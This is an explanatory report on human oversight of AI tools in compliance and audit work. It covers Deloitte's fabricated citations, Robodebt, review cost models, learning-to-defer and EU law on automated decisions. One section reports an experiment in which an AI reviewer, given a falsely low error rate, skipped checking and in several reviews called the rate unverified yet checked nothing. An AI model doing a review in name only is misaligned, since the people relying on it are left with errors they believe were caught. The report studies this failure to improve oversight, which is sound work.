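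In a letter to Australia's finance department, Deloitte (2025) said its staff had used AI for two publishing tasks just before issuing the report. They used it to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" the citations, using a list of sources and a style guide. The firm's AI tool ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Formatting a citation is clerical work, but completing one means supplying missing information, and a model that lacks the information may invent it. Reviewers who saw the job as formatting may not have expected it to introduce new books.

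Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because anyone can look up a book in a library catalogue. A welfare academic outside the project raised concerns about the errors, according to a media enquiry that DEWR released. A newspaper then asked Deloitte about four of the sources.

Deloitte's two accounts of its review are hard to reconcile. In its September letter, Deloitte said its staff had been trained to check AI output against source materials and had reviewed the output as their training and firm policy required, but had not caught every error. In an October letter to DEWR, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". An outsider can't tell whether the reviewers read the footnotes and missed the problem or never read them. A log of the sources they opened would have shown which happened.

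DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) describes the September changes to Deloitte's report as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes, and DEWR published another corrected version in February 2026. According to TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI*, the original also contained an invented quotation from a court, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its AU$440,000 contract. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI 'made up citations' in report* notes that the review found widespread problems with the computer system. These findings may well be right despite the false references, but readers could not use those references to check them.

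A compulsory approval step would not necessarily have helped. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches for academic papers and summarises them, pausing at certain points until the user approves the work. After about 15 minutes with the tool, 63 people, mostly students and researchers, rated on a five-point scale how far they trusted its summaries and reports without additional human checking. Twenty-two of them (35%) chose 4 or 5.

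This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because saying that one trusts a summary is different from approving it unread, and nobody observed what the participants would do with a review that had their name on it. People who trusted the tool more also expected it to save them more time, although none had completed a full review, so both answers may partly reflect a general liking for AI. But Islam and colleagues identify a weakness in their own design, which lets a user pass every checkpoint with a single confirmation. They suggest requiring more effort where a mistake would do most harm, for example by making the user open a cited source or confirm a particular claim against it. They also cite earlier research in which steps that forced people to think reduced excessive reliance on AI, but people rated those designs as less useful. A company that chooses its tools by staff satisfaction may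 therefore choose the one that makes checking easiest to skip.

### Removing the check

The court case that Deloitte's AI summarised was a challenge to Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments. Robodebt compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income from tax records, which it often spread evenly over the year. If someone earned AU$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, their income would average AU$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year. They would seem to have hidden income while out of work, although their payslips would show that they had not.

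Compliance officers investigated such discrepancies and contacted the people involved until the government automated this work. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during one phase of the scheme, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). Notices based on incorrect or misapplied data therefore went out without anyone reviewing them.

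The scheme's targets left no time for review. The aim was to raise as many debts in a week as the department had usually raised in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that by late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. If a proper check takes two hours, checking 20,000 notices a week takes 40,000 hours, or about 1,000 full-time officers. Any organisation can do the same calculation for its own sign-offs without access to the files.

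Robodebt used simple automation and no language model. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who calls it "not technically an AI system" and sums up the inquiry's message as a need for a human in the loop. A human was needed, but a clerk who signed 20,000 notices using the same averaged figures would have changed nothing. The clerk would have needed the time to ask for payslips and the authority to cancel a debt. Somebody also needed to question the decision to use averaging, because it affected every case. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the inquiry's description of the system as "extremely rigid" because its rules stayed in force until a person changed them.

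Robodebt removed the check openly. The loss is harder to notice when a check survives in name, especially if another company carries it out. The pump maker, for example, may vet Harbourfile by relying on a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor's assessment of a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. In 2026, The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported allegations against Delve, a start-up that sells AI software to help companies obtain such reports. An anonymous writer who claimed to be a former client alleged that Delve had fabricated evidence of security controls and generated identical audit reports, and that unaccredited overseas firms had done the certifying.

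The allegations are unproven, and Delve's founders deny them, calling them a smear campaign. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* states that the company issues no audit reports, and that independent licensed auditors test the controls and sign the final reports. It also says that similar wording is normal because companies follow the same standards, and that Delve's pre-filled policies and meeting minutes are templates that customers must review and finish themselves.

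Even if Delve's account is entirely correct, the quality of a report produced this way depends on two pieces of human work that the buyer never sees. The customer has to correct the templates to describe what the company really does, and the auditor has to test whether the company does what they describe. In Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, lawyers advise buyers to ask which systems a report covers, when the testing took place and how independent the auditor was. They add that buyers should be curious about a record of zero incidents across dozens of organisations. The pump maker could also test one control itself, for instance by asking Harbourfile for the dated record of its last attempt to restore customers' files from a backup.

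### Five measures and how they mislead

An organisation can look for an empty check in its records of reviewers' work, or it can set reviewers a test. Each measure can make an empty check look real and a real one look empty:

| Measure | An empty check looks real if | A real check looks empty if |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reviewers reject a few files at random | The tool is seldom wrong |
| Time per file | Reviewers leave files open while they do something else | Experts know which two pages to read |
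| Evidence opened | The software makes everyone click on every source | Reviewers check the facts outside the software |
| Seeded errors | The errors are obvious, or look like tests | The errors are harder than any that occur in practice |
| Blind second review | Both reviewers have the same gap in their knowledge | Careful people often disagree about such files |

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it can fall, as ComplianceNLP's did, either because the tool has improved or because reviewers are checking less. A reviewer who handles 200 files a month and catches three quarters of the tool's errors has about a 5% chance of making no overrides in a month if the tool makes errors in about 2% of files. That chance rises to about 86% if the tool makes errors in about 0.1% of files. The override rate means little until the organisation knows how often the tool is wrong, which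 it can't learn from overrides alone.

Time per file is most useful as a lower limit, because a reviewer who approves a four-page summary after ten seconds has not read it. Averages are less useful because they can hide reviews this short. Someone who spends 30 minutes on each of five files and 20 seconds on each of the other 95 averages just under two minutes. That may be a sensible use of the time if the five files carried the greatest risk, but probably not if they were just the first five of the week.

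A log of the evidence that reviewers open is a better measure of whether they are really checking. At AccComp, such a log would have shown that accountants rarely looked at the program's explanations. At Deloitte, anyone who tried to open the false references would have found nothing there. But reviewers can open a source without reading it, and if an organisation rewards them for opening sources, they will open more without necessarily reading more. The log also can't show whether reviewers knew about anything the tool left out.

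Planting errors for reviewers to find tests the check directly. This would have worked even at AccComp, where the program made too few mistakes for overrides to reveal anything. The result depends largely on how hard the errors are to spot. The workers who checked emissions figures caught most mistyped numbers but missed most errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. A company that plants only typing mistakes will therefore overestimate its reviewers. It should plant the kinds of error its tool makes, including omissions, and remove any that reviewers miss before somebody acts on them. Frequent tests may also make reviewers more alert, which improves their work but means the results overstate how well they would check without the tests.

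A few seeded errors can expose a bad check more easily than they can confirm a good one. A reviewer who normally catches half of errors would miss five out of five only about 3% of the time, so five misses are a clear warning. But a reviewer who normally catches only 60% would find all five about 8% of the time.

In a blind second review, another person decides the same file from the original documents, without seeing the tool's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. This measure takes the most work, since someone has to read Northmoor's 300 pages again, but it can find mistakes that nobody thought to plant. Disagreement alone doesn't show who was wrong. Suppose the first reviewer accepted the tool's recommendation on 100 files, and the second reached a different decision on 12 of them. A senior colleague, who doesn't know who decided what, then judges the second reviewer right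 about seven and the tool right about five. The first reviewer let at least seven bad recommendations through, but counting all 12 disagreements as mistakes would have overstated the problem. The second reviewer must also still do some of this work by hand. At AccComp, two accountants who had both relied on the program for years might have agreed with each other and both left out the depreciation differences.

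None of these measures by itself explains why a check is failing. If a reviewer misses a seeded error, a manager can return the file, say it contains a mistake, and ask the reviewer to find it. A reviewer who finds it within minutes has the skill but wasn't looking, perhaps for lack of time. One who still can't find it needs training, or should not sign.

Even a reviewer who passes all five tests may have no effect on decisions. If the pump maker's reviewers refused 12 suppliers last year and the purchasing department bought from nine of them anyway, the reviewers' logs would still look excellent. To detect this, the company has to compare the list of refused suppliers with its payment records.

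## Which cases are worth a person's time?

Once an organisation knows what share of errors its reviewers catch, for instance by planting known errors in files, it can work out which files to give them. Sending them every file means paying for many checks that change nothing, and may leave too little time for the ones that matter. But if reviewers see too few files, mistakes get through that cost far more than a review.

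### When a review pays for itself

Suppose the pump maker's tool has recommended approving a supplier, and a manager must decide whether anyone should check the recommendation. Let p be the chance that the tool is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer would catch the mistake, and L the loss if nobody does. The review then prevents an expected loss of p × d × L. If it costs c, it pays when

p × d × L > c, or equivalently p > c / (d × L).

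Suppose a review takes an hour and costs €60, an uncaught mistake costs €20,000, and reviewers catch 70% of mistakes. Review then saves money on average if the tool is wrong in more than 0.43% of files, or about one in 233. If reviewers catch only 10% of mistakes, review saves money only if the tool is wrong in more than 3% of files, or about one in 33.

Careless review therefore makes review itself look wasteful. Suppose the tool gets ten files in 1,000 wrong. Careful reviewers catch seven of the mistakes, which saves €140,000, while careless reviewers catch one, which saves €20,000. Both groups take the same time and cost €60,000. A manager who saw only the careless reviewers' results might cancel the reviews, which would make the company €40,000 better off, but getting the reviewers to do the job properly would make it €120,000 better off.

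Careless reviews are often cheap, so the manager should consider what a full review would add. A two-minute glance that costs €2 and catches 10% of mistakes pays for itself whenever the tool is wrong more than 0.1% of the time. A full review costs €58 more and catches another 60% of mistakes, so it is worth the extra money when the tool is wrong more than about 0.48% of the time.

The rule also does not account for reviewers sometimes overturning correct recommendations. If they overturn 1% of them and each mistake costs €2,000, the threshold rises from 0.43% to 0.57%.

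### What oversight costs

The most quoted figure for the cost of review comes from *Where AI agents pay off* (mid-2026), by the consulting firm McKinsey. It estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running an AI agent on a customer-service task in a bank. Tokens make up another 20 to 25%.

This figure covers one kind of task in one industry, and McKinsey gives no sample size or method. It leaves out fixed costs, such as cloud services and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey adds that tokens cost much more in heavy tasks such as writing code. A later McKinsey report on financial crime repeats the figure, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* (2026). The figure still comes from customer service, so it does not measure the share that oversight takes in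 anti-money-laundering work.

A high share of spending on oversight also doesn't show that a bank reviews too much. If oversight costs €3 a case and tokens €1, oversight makes up 75% of the total. If the price of tokens then falls to 25 cents, the share rises to 92%, although reviewers do the same work as before. Total spending on tokens can still grow when their price falls. *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* (Bautzer, 2026) reports another McKinsey estimate, that token spending could easily reach 20% of banks' labour costs.

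Banks want to be selective about which cases people review because of the estimated cost. For customer onboarding, McKinsey expects risk and functional experts to review 10 to 20% of an AI agent's runs. At €60 a review, checking 15% of runs costs an average of €9 a run, compared with €60 a run for checking them all. The financial-crime report suggests checking samples instead of every output, but warns that in regulated work this is a decision about compliance and risk as well as efficiency. The institution that tested ComplianceNLP expected all its future savings to come from reviewing less.

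### Sending each case to someone who can decide it

The idea that a machine should hand over its doubtful cases is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that, under this rule, the system abstains when the expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed cost of abstaining. With the pump maker's figures, the tool would hand over any file it had more than a 0.3% chance of getting wrong. This threshold is lower than 0.43% because the rule doesn't account for the mistakes that reviewers miss.

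Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities, and a tool's confidence scores may not be accurate. Suppose the tool reports a 0.3% chance of error on each of 1,000 files and the true figure is 1%. The pump maker would skip the reviews and miss a net gain of €80,000. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best rule when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each type of answer. The pump maker could, for example, review approvals more readily than refusals. To set these thresholds, it would have to check a random sample of files and compare the results with the tool's scores.

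Even a perfect confidence score measures only how likely the tool is to be wrong, not how likely a reviewer is to catch the mistake. Suppose the tool has a 20% chance of being wrong about a supplier whose filings are in a language no reviewer can read, and reviewers would catch only 5% of such mistakes. In another file, it has a 5% chance of misreading a contract, and reviewers would catch 90% of those errors. A system that selects files by confidence alone would send the first file for review, even though a review has a 1% chance of correcting an error there and a 4.5% chance in the second.

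Methods that estimate both chances are called "learning to defer". *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents one for fraud review. One model estimates whether an application to open a bank account is fraudulent. A second learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to be right about a given application. A program then assigns a whole batch of applications at once, so that nobody receives more than they can handle. Earlier methods needed every analyst's opinion on every training case, which no bank has, but this one needs only one opinion per case.

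The researchers tested it on a million synthetic applications, based on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model picked out suspicious applications, and the system divided these among nine simulated analysts and a classifier. The table gives the cost of errors per 100 alerts at the main cost setting, where letting in one fraudster costs 1 and refusing one honest applicant costs 0.057:

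| Who decides | Alert model flags 5% of honest applicants | Alert model flags 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: refuse them all | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and classifier, cases assigned at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| An earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| The new method | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Alves and colleagues tried six combinations of alert rate and cost setting and report an average saving of 8.4%, roughly the gap between the new method and the earlier one. The results imply a saving of about 13% over random assignment. In one combination, the new method did no better than random assignment, and the model of the analysts did no better than chance at ranking how likely they were to be right.

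The analysts in this test were simulated with formulas, so they never got tired or bored, and they did not check less as the tool improved. *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) explains that no public data exist on how real fraud analysts decide such cases, and supplies 50 more simulated analysts. The test shows that the assignment method can work if analysts' errors follow patterns that a model can learn, but nobody has shown how far real analysts' errors follow such patterns.

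Limits on staff time change which cases should go to whom. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an analyst who is better than all their colleagues at everything. Simple learning to defer would send that analyst every case, when they should get only the hardest ones. But handling only the hardest cases would make their record look worse than their colleagues'. Alves and colleagues therefore suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, to compare analysts fairly and to update the model of how each one decides.

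Staff limits also affect which files get reviewed. Suppose a critical supplier's file takes six hours to review and has a 4% chance of containing a mistake, while a renewal takes one hour and has a 1% chance. With L and d as before, reviewing the critical file prevents an expected loss of €560 for €360 of work, and reviewing the renewal prevents €140 for €60, so both are worth reviewing. But if the pump maker has only 60 hours, reviewing ten critical files would prevent expected losses of €5,600, while reviewing 60 renewals would prevent €8,400. A short-staffed team should rank files by the loss prevented per hour, although this can put the files that look most important last. If many of the files left unreviewed would still prevent more loss than they cost to review, the company needs more reviewers. Bank of America put off reaching that conclusion for years.

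### Losses that the average hides

The renewals come first in that example only because every mistake costs €20,000. Real losses vary widely. Suppose most mistakes cost €10,000 but one in 2,000 costs €20 million, perhaps because a bad part gets into pumps already in use. The average is still about €20,000. But if the tool is wrong in 0.5% of files, a €20 million mistake happens about once in 400,000 files, and the pump maker has almost certainly never seen one. The average loss in its records will be €10,000, which doubles the threshold to 0.86%, so the pump maker would stop reviewing files that it should review.

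An average also treats one loss of €20 million as no worse than 2,000 losses of €10,000, even if the single loss would bankrupt the company. So some types of file are worth reviewing every time, whatever the tool's score. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB suggests choosing these types by the effect on the customer, the value at risk, the uncertainty and whether anyone can reverse the decision. An approval that the pump maker can withdraw next week needs less checking than a payment it can't recover.

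Some reviews are worth doing even if they rarely catch anything. Pan notes that a bank may have to keep a checkpoint for audit or accountability. Reviews also give juniors the practice they need, and checking randomly chosen files shows how often the tool is wrong. To include these benefits in the rule, the company can add their value to p × d × L. A review that costs €60 is then worth doing if it prevents €40 of losses and teaches a junior something worth €30.

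A company seldom learns that a refusal was a mistake, so if it estimates p only from known failures, it will review too few refusals. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* describes the same problem at banks, which may learn that a purchase was fraudulent only if they let it through.

### How long should a check last?

The rule covers only whether to review a case, but reviewers also decide how long to spend on it. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) argues that studies of AI usually measure the time it saves but not the time lost as a result. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once, then lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

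Suppose two analysts use AI to write a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and accepts it after six minutes, leaving the wrong figures for someone to deal with later. Lijo proposes reporting the time saved together with the extra errors that get through, and dividing the first by the second. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if correcting an error takes less than 600 minutes (18 / 0.03).

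Lijo applies this to an experiment in which consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4, now an old model, handled it badly. Without AI, 84.5% got it right, in an average of 37.7 minutes. With GPT-4 and some training in using it, 60% got it right, in 26.2 minutes. The AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. In another example, experts took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished version. If they review every output, even a perfect and instant AI can make the work at most 3.7 times faster.

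Lijo then models the review itself. A draft contains an error with probability q. If the error is there, a reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find it, so the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Fixing an error during the review takes R minutes, and one that gets through costs C minutes later. The reviewer should not check at all if q is below

q† = κ / (C − R),

and should otherwise check for κ × ln(q/q†) minutes. With Lijo's figures of κ = 5, R = 10 and C = 600, q† is 0.85%, and the model gives these results:

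| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors caught | Drafts that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | none | 0.5% |

When the share of AI drafts with an error falls from 10% to 2%, a sensible reviewer checks less, so the work gets faster but just as many bad drafts go out. To let fewer errors through, the company has to make errors quicker to find, for example by linking each figure to its source. The exact result depends on how the chance of finding an error rises with time spent checking, and on each draft having at most one error.

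Trusting the AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. Suppose the drafts are wrong ten times as often as the reviewer believes, and often enough that even this reviewer checks a little. The reviewer saves about 12 minutes of work a draft, but the company loses 33.5 minutes a draft after accounting for the extra errors. If the reviewer instead thinks the drafts are wrong ten times as often as they are, the company loses only 7 minutes a draft. A manager who has to guess a tool's error rate therefore risks less time by guessing too high.

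Lijo tested some of these predictions, but with AI models as reviewers instead of people. In 540 sessions, Claude models wrote or reviewed briefs containing nine figures from company filings. Each draft for review had at most one planted error. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up any line in the filings. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine lines would save time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

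When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But the model predicts a gradual increase, whereas the reviewer almost always looked up either everything or nothing. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three quarters of the reviews. At 10% and above, it looked up all nine lines in every review.

Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. It saved 21 minutes of checking a draft but lost 135 minutes to errors. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

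The reviewer's arithmetic was correct, since 3% is below 4.5%, but the error rate it received was wrong. Whoever supplies that rate largely decides what gets checked, and in a company that may be the tool's vendor. The experiment is weak evidence about people, who seldom receive such exact prices and may not follow them. It also used only one reviewing model. Lijo, who works on an AI product, prepared the paper with help from Claude.

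### How many clean audits before review can stop?

If a tool is wrong less often than the threshold, routine review should stop. But the company has to know the error rate first, and a run of good results may be luck. Suppose the tool is wrong with probability q. The chance that k randomly chosen files are all correct is (1 − q)^k. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than q, the company needs this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

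k ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Lijo applies it to the decision to drop review. The pump maker's threshold of 0.43% requires about 700 audits without an error, which cost €42,000 at €60 each.

That number assumes that the auditors catch every error. If they catch 70%, the pump maker needs about 1,000 clean audits, and if they catch 10%, about 7,000. Auditors who catch only 10% would report 700 clean files about 74% of the time even if the tool was wrong at exactly the threshold rate, so careless auditing can easily make it look safe to stop auditing.

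Good tools can also fail this test. A tool that is wrong in 0.1% of files, less than a quarter of the threshold, has about an even chance of making at least one mistake in 700. To allow one mistake, the pump maker needs about 1,100 audits.

A large bank could audit 700 alerts in a week, but the pump maker checks only a few hundred suppliers a year. By the time it has audited 700, the vendor will probably have changed the model, and results for the old model may not apply to the new one. Results also apply only to the kind of file in the sample, so 700 clean renewals would be weak evidence about new suppliers with foreign owners. For a company this size, the practical choice is to keep reviewing the files where a mistake would do the most harm and to stop reviewing the rest without statistical proof that this is safe. It should record that choice as an accepted risk.

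Lijo checked all 140 briefs in his own experiment and found that the model that wrote the drafts had made no mistakes of its own. If these counted as independent audits, its error rate was below 2.1% with 95% confidence, which meant that nobody needed to review its work at the prices in the instructions. He could not have reached that conclusion without checking every brief.

### Who has the final say

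A company that stops routine review usually lets the tool decide and asks a person to step in when the tool can't. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority to study how this affects the person's effort. In the model, the AI finds the organisation's preferred option with probability E. The person can also investigate, which takes effort, and may prefer a different option. The person's favourite option is worth b to them, and the AI's choice is worth βb, where β is at most 1.

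When the person has the final say, they can investigate and replace the AI's choice with their own, so extra effort is worth b(1 − Eβ) to them. When the AI has the final say, the person's findings count only if the AI finds nothing, so extra effort is worth b(1 − E). The second value is never higher than the first and is usually lower, so people investigate less when the AI decides. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, people also investigate less as the AI gets better, whoever has the final say, which Athey and colleagues compare to falling asleep at the wheel.

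In a simple version of the model, where b is 1 and the cost of effort rises with its square, the person succeeds in finding out with probability 1 − Eβ or 1 − E. Take an AI that succeeds 80% of the time and a β of 0.5. The person finds out 60% of the time with the final say and 20% without it. If the person's favourite is worth 0.9 to the organisation and the AI's choice is worth 1, the organisation gets 0.86 when the person decides and 0.84 when the AI does. With an AI that succeeds 90% of the time, the order reverses, at 0.90 and 0.91. (A formula in the paper implies that the AI should decide in both cases, but it has a ratio upside down.)

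A mediocre AI can be worse than none. If the person is equally happy with the AI's choice (β = 1), an AI that succeeds 45% of the time reduces the organisation's payoff from 0.90 to 0.70. This happens because the person stops looking and the AI often finds nothing. The simple version exaggerates the drop, since it assumes that a person without AI always finds the answer. Still, Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sensibly choose a less reliable AI than it could have, or one whose choices its staff dislike, so that the staff keep working.

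This affects the review rule because d, the share of mistakes reviewers catch, may fall when p, the tool's error rate, falls. Suppose that rate drops from 3% to 1%, but reviewers relax and catch only 10% of mistakes instead of 70%. In 1,000 files, they used to catch 21 of 30 mistakes and now catch one of 10. Nine mistakes get through either way, so the company has paid for a better tool without reducing bad approvals.

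Athey and colleagues offer a theory without data, and it assumes the human decision-maker cares only about the options and the effort. A named compliance officer who could lose their career over a bad approval has another reason to check the file carefully. Deliberately buying a worse tool would also be odd. A company could get some of the same benefit by having the tool withhold its recommendation on a random share of files, so that reviewers regularly have to decide from the evidence.

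### When reports cost almost nothing

The cases so far have come from the company's own files, but many others are reported by people who don't have to review them. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled this problem for banks that report suspicious payments to the authorities. In the model, the government sees only whether a bank filed a report. It fines the bank if investigators find laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

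A bank will report a payment whenever the expected fine for not reporting it exceeds the cost of the report. Suppose a payment has a one in 100,000 chance of leading to a €2 million fine, so the expected fine is €20. If a report takes €60 of staff time, the bank doesn't file one. If the fine rises to €10 million, the expected fine is €100 and the bank reports. With high enough fines, it reports everything, and investigators learn no more than if it had reported nothing. In Takáts's model, very high fines lead to no more prosecutions than having no fines, and society also pays for the reports.

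AI can produce the same result without any change in the fine. If it writes the report for €2, the bank will report the payment with the expected fine of €20. In Takáts's 2006 version, the highest fine that does not cause over-reporting is proportional to the cost of a report, so cutting that cost by 90% also cuts the highest safe fine by 90%. Takáts warned that new technology could have this effect and suggested that governments charge banks a fee for each report.

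The American evidence fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Fines and reports rose steeply from the late 1990s to 2004, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999, but that may be because investigators turned to other crimes after September 2001. In Italy, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* that banks filed more reports after inspections and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones, so pressure can produce useful reports as well as useless ones.

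The same thing can happen inside a company. If managers blame the vendor of a screening tool for every missed problem but never for a false alarm, the vendor will make the tool flag more. Suppose the pump maker's compliance team receives 40 flags a month, of which ten matter, and has time to read them all. AI then makes flags so easy to produce that 400 arrive, of which 15 matter. If the team still reads only 40, chosen at random, it will find one or two of the 15.

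This problem affects both the sending and the answering of supplier questionnaires. The pump maker can now send 200 questions to every supplier with almost no effort, and the suppliers can have AI answer them. A long, careful answer used to show that someone at Northmoor had spent a day on it, but now AI may have written it.

AI could also help the team that receives the flags. In Takáts's model, reports lose their value because investigators can't tell a strong suspicion from a weak one. If an AI could read all 400 flags and rank them well, the team would find more problems than before. But it would rank them by what the senders wrote, and a sender who wants attention can use AI to make a weak case sound strong.

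The safer remedy is to make senders bear some of the burden of reading. The compliance team could limit each department to 20 escalations a month, except in emergencies, and ask it to rank them. The team could also ask suppliers only questions whose answers might change the decision, and have someone check one answer in each questionnaire against a document or by phone.

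## What must a person decide by law?

The law can require a person to review a file even when the company calculates that it isn't worth a person's time. Some rules require a person to take part in the decision. Others require only that a person be able to step in, and some hold the company responsible for the result, however it was reached. The table gives the position as of December 2026. Binding texts create legal duties, while guidance describes what a regulator or prosecutor will look for.

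| Text | Status | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU data protection law) | Binding | A human part in significant decisions about individuals, with exceptions | May 2018 |
| Anti-money-laundering regulation, Article 76(5) (EU) | Binding | Human intervention in decisions about customers | 10 July 2027 |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, section 80 (UK) | Binding | Human intervention if the individual asks | Fully since 5 February 2026 |
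| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Binding | Human oversight of "high-risk" systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 inside products |
| Due-diligence directive, CSDDD (EU) | Binding through national laws | Action against harm in supply chains | July 2029 |
| AI risk guidelines (Singapore) | Guidance | Oversight, and responsibility for bought-in AI | October 2027 and October 2028 |
| Justice Department questions (US) | Guidance for prosecutors | An account of how the company checks its AI | September 2024 |

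### Taking the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The right belongs only to human beings, so a self-employed engineer has it but a company such as Northmoor does not.

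The word "solely" matters most for compliance teams. Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, a decision falls outside the article only if the human reviewer has the authority and competence to change it and considers all the relevant data. A signature alone isn't enough, because a company could then avoid the article by having someone approve every decision without reviewing it. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed. Uber argued that its staff had made the decisions, but the court found that their contribution was little more than symbolic.

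In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU extended the article to companies that only supply a score. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court was also worried that people would otherwise lack protection, because the lender couldn't explain how the score was calculated and SCHUFA could refuse to, on the grounds that it had decided nothing.

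The ruling follows what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. In *Automated decisions in KYC* (2026), the software vendor Meelo tells compliance teams to work out where automated risk assessment ends and automated decision-making begins. After SCHUFA, that boundary depends on what the vendor's customers do with the assessment. If the pump maker buys scores for self-employed engineers and refuses everyone who scores badly, the vendor may count in law as the decision-maker.

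It is harder to say how much reliance is too much. A lender that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with poor scores may be following the score blindly, or its officers may be checking each case and usually agreeing with the score. The lender has a much better defence if it keeps records of the evidence its officers opened and their reasons for agreeing than if it has only their signatures.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million for suspending and removing drivers automatically. The case began when the French authority, CNIL, received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found that no human intervened when Uber suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, or temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. Even a temporary suspension counted as significant,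 because a blocked driver can't earn. Uber will appeal and says its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

The fine is a warning to companies that screen self-employed suppliers. Compliance software looks for suspected fraud too, and mind's *Netherlands*, a news report on the fine, notes that the drivers are self-employed and paid by the trip. But the authority found that no person was involved, so its decision doesn't settle how thorough a human review must be.

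Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a digital-rights group that opposes the rewrite, describes it as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EU governments then began negotiating their own version, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that this compromise appears to drop the change to Article 22. The existing wording applies until the EU adopts a new one.

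### Decisions about bank customers

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation is more specific. It will apply from 10 July 2027 to banks and most other businesses that have to check their customers for money laundering. Article 76(5) (official text on EUR-Lex) lets them make decisions using automated processes or AI, subject to conditions. The systems may use only data from the business's customer checks. The customer must be able to get an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity. There must also be "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to make the checks on a customer stricter or lighter.

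This goes further than the GDPR in two ways. It covers companies as well as individuals, so Northmoor would have this protection as a bank's customer, though it has none as the pump maker's supplier. It also covers every decision to accept a customer. People seldom complain about being accepted, so a rule that relied on complaints would never apply to a money launderer whom the software had approved.

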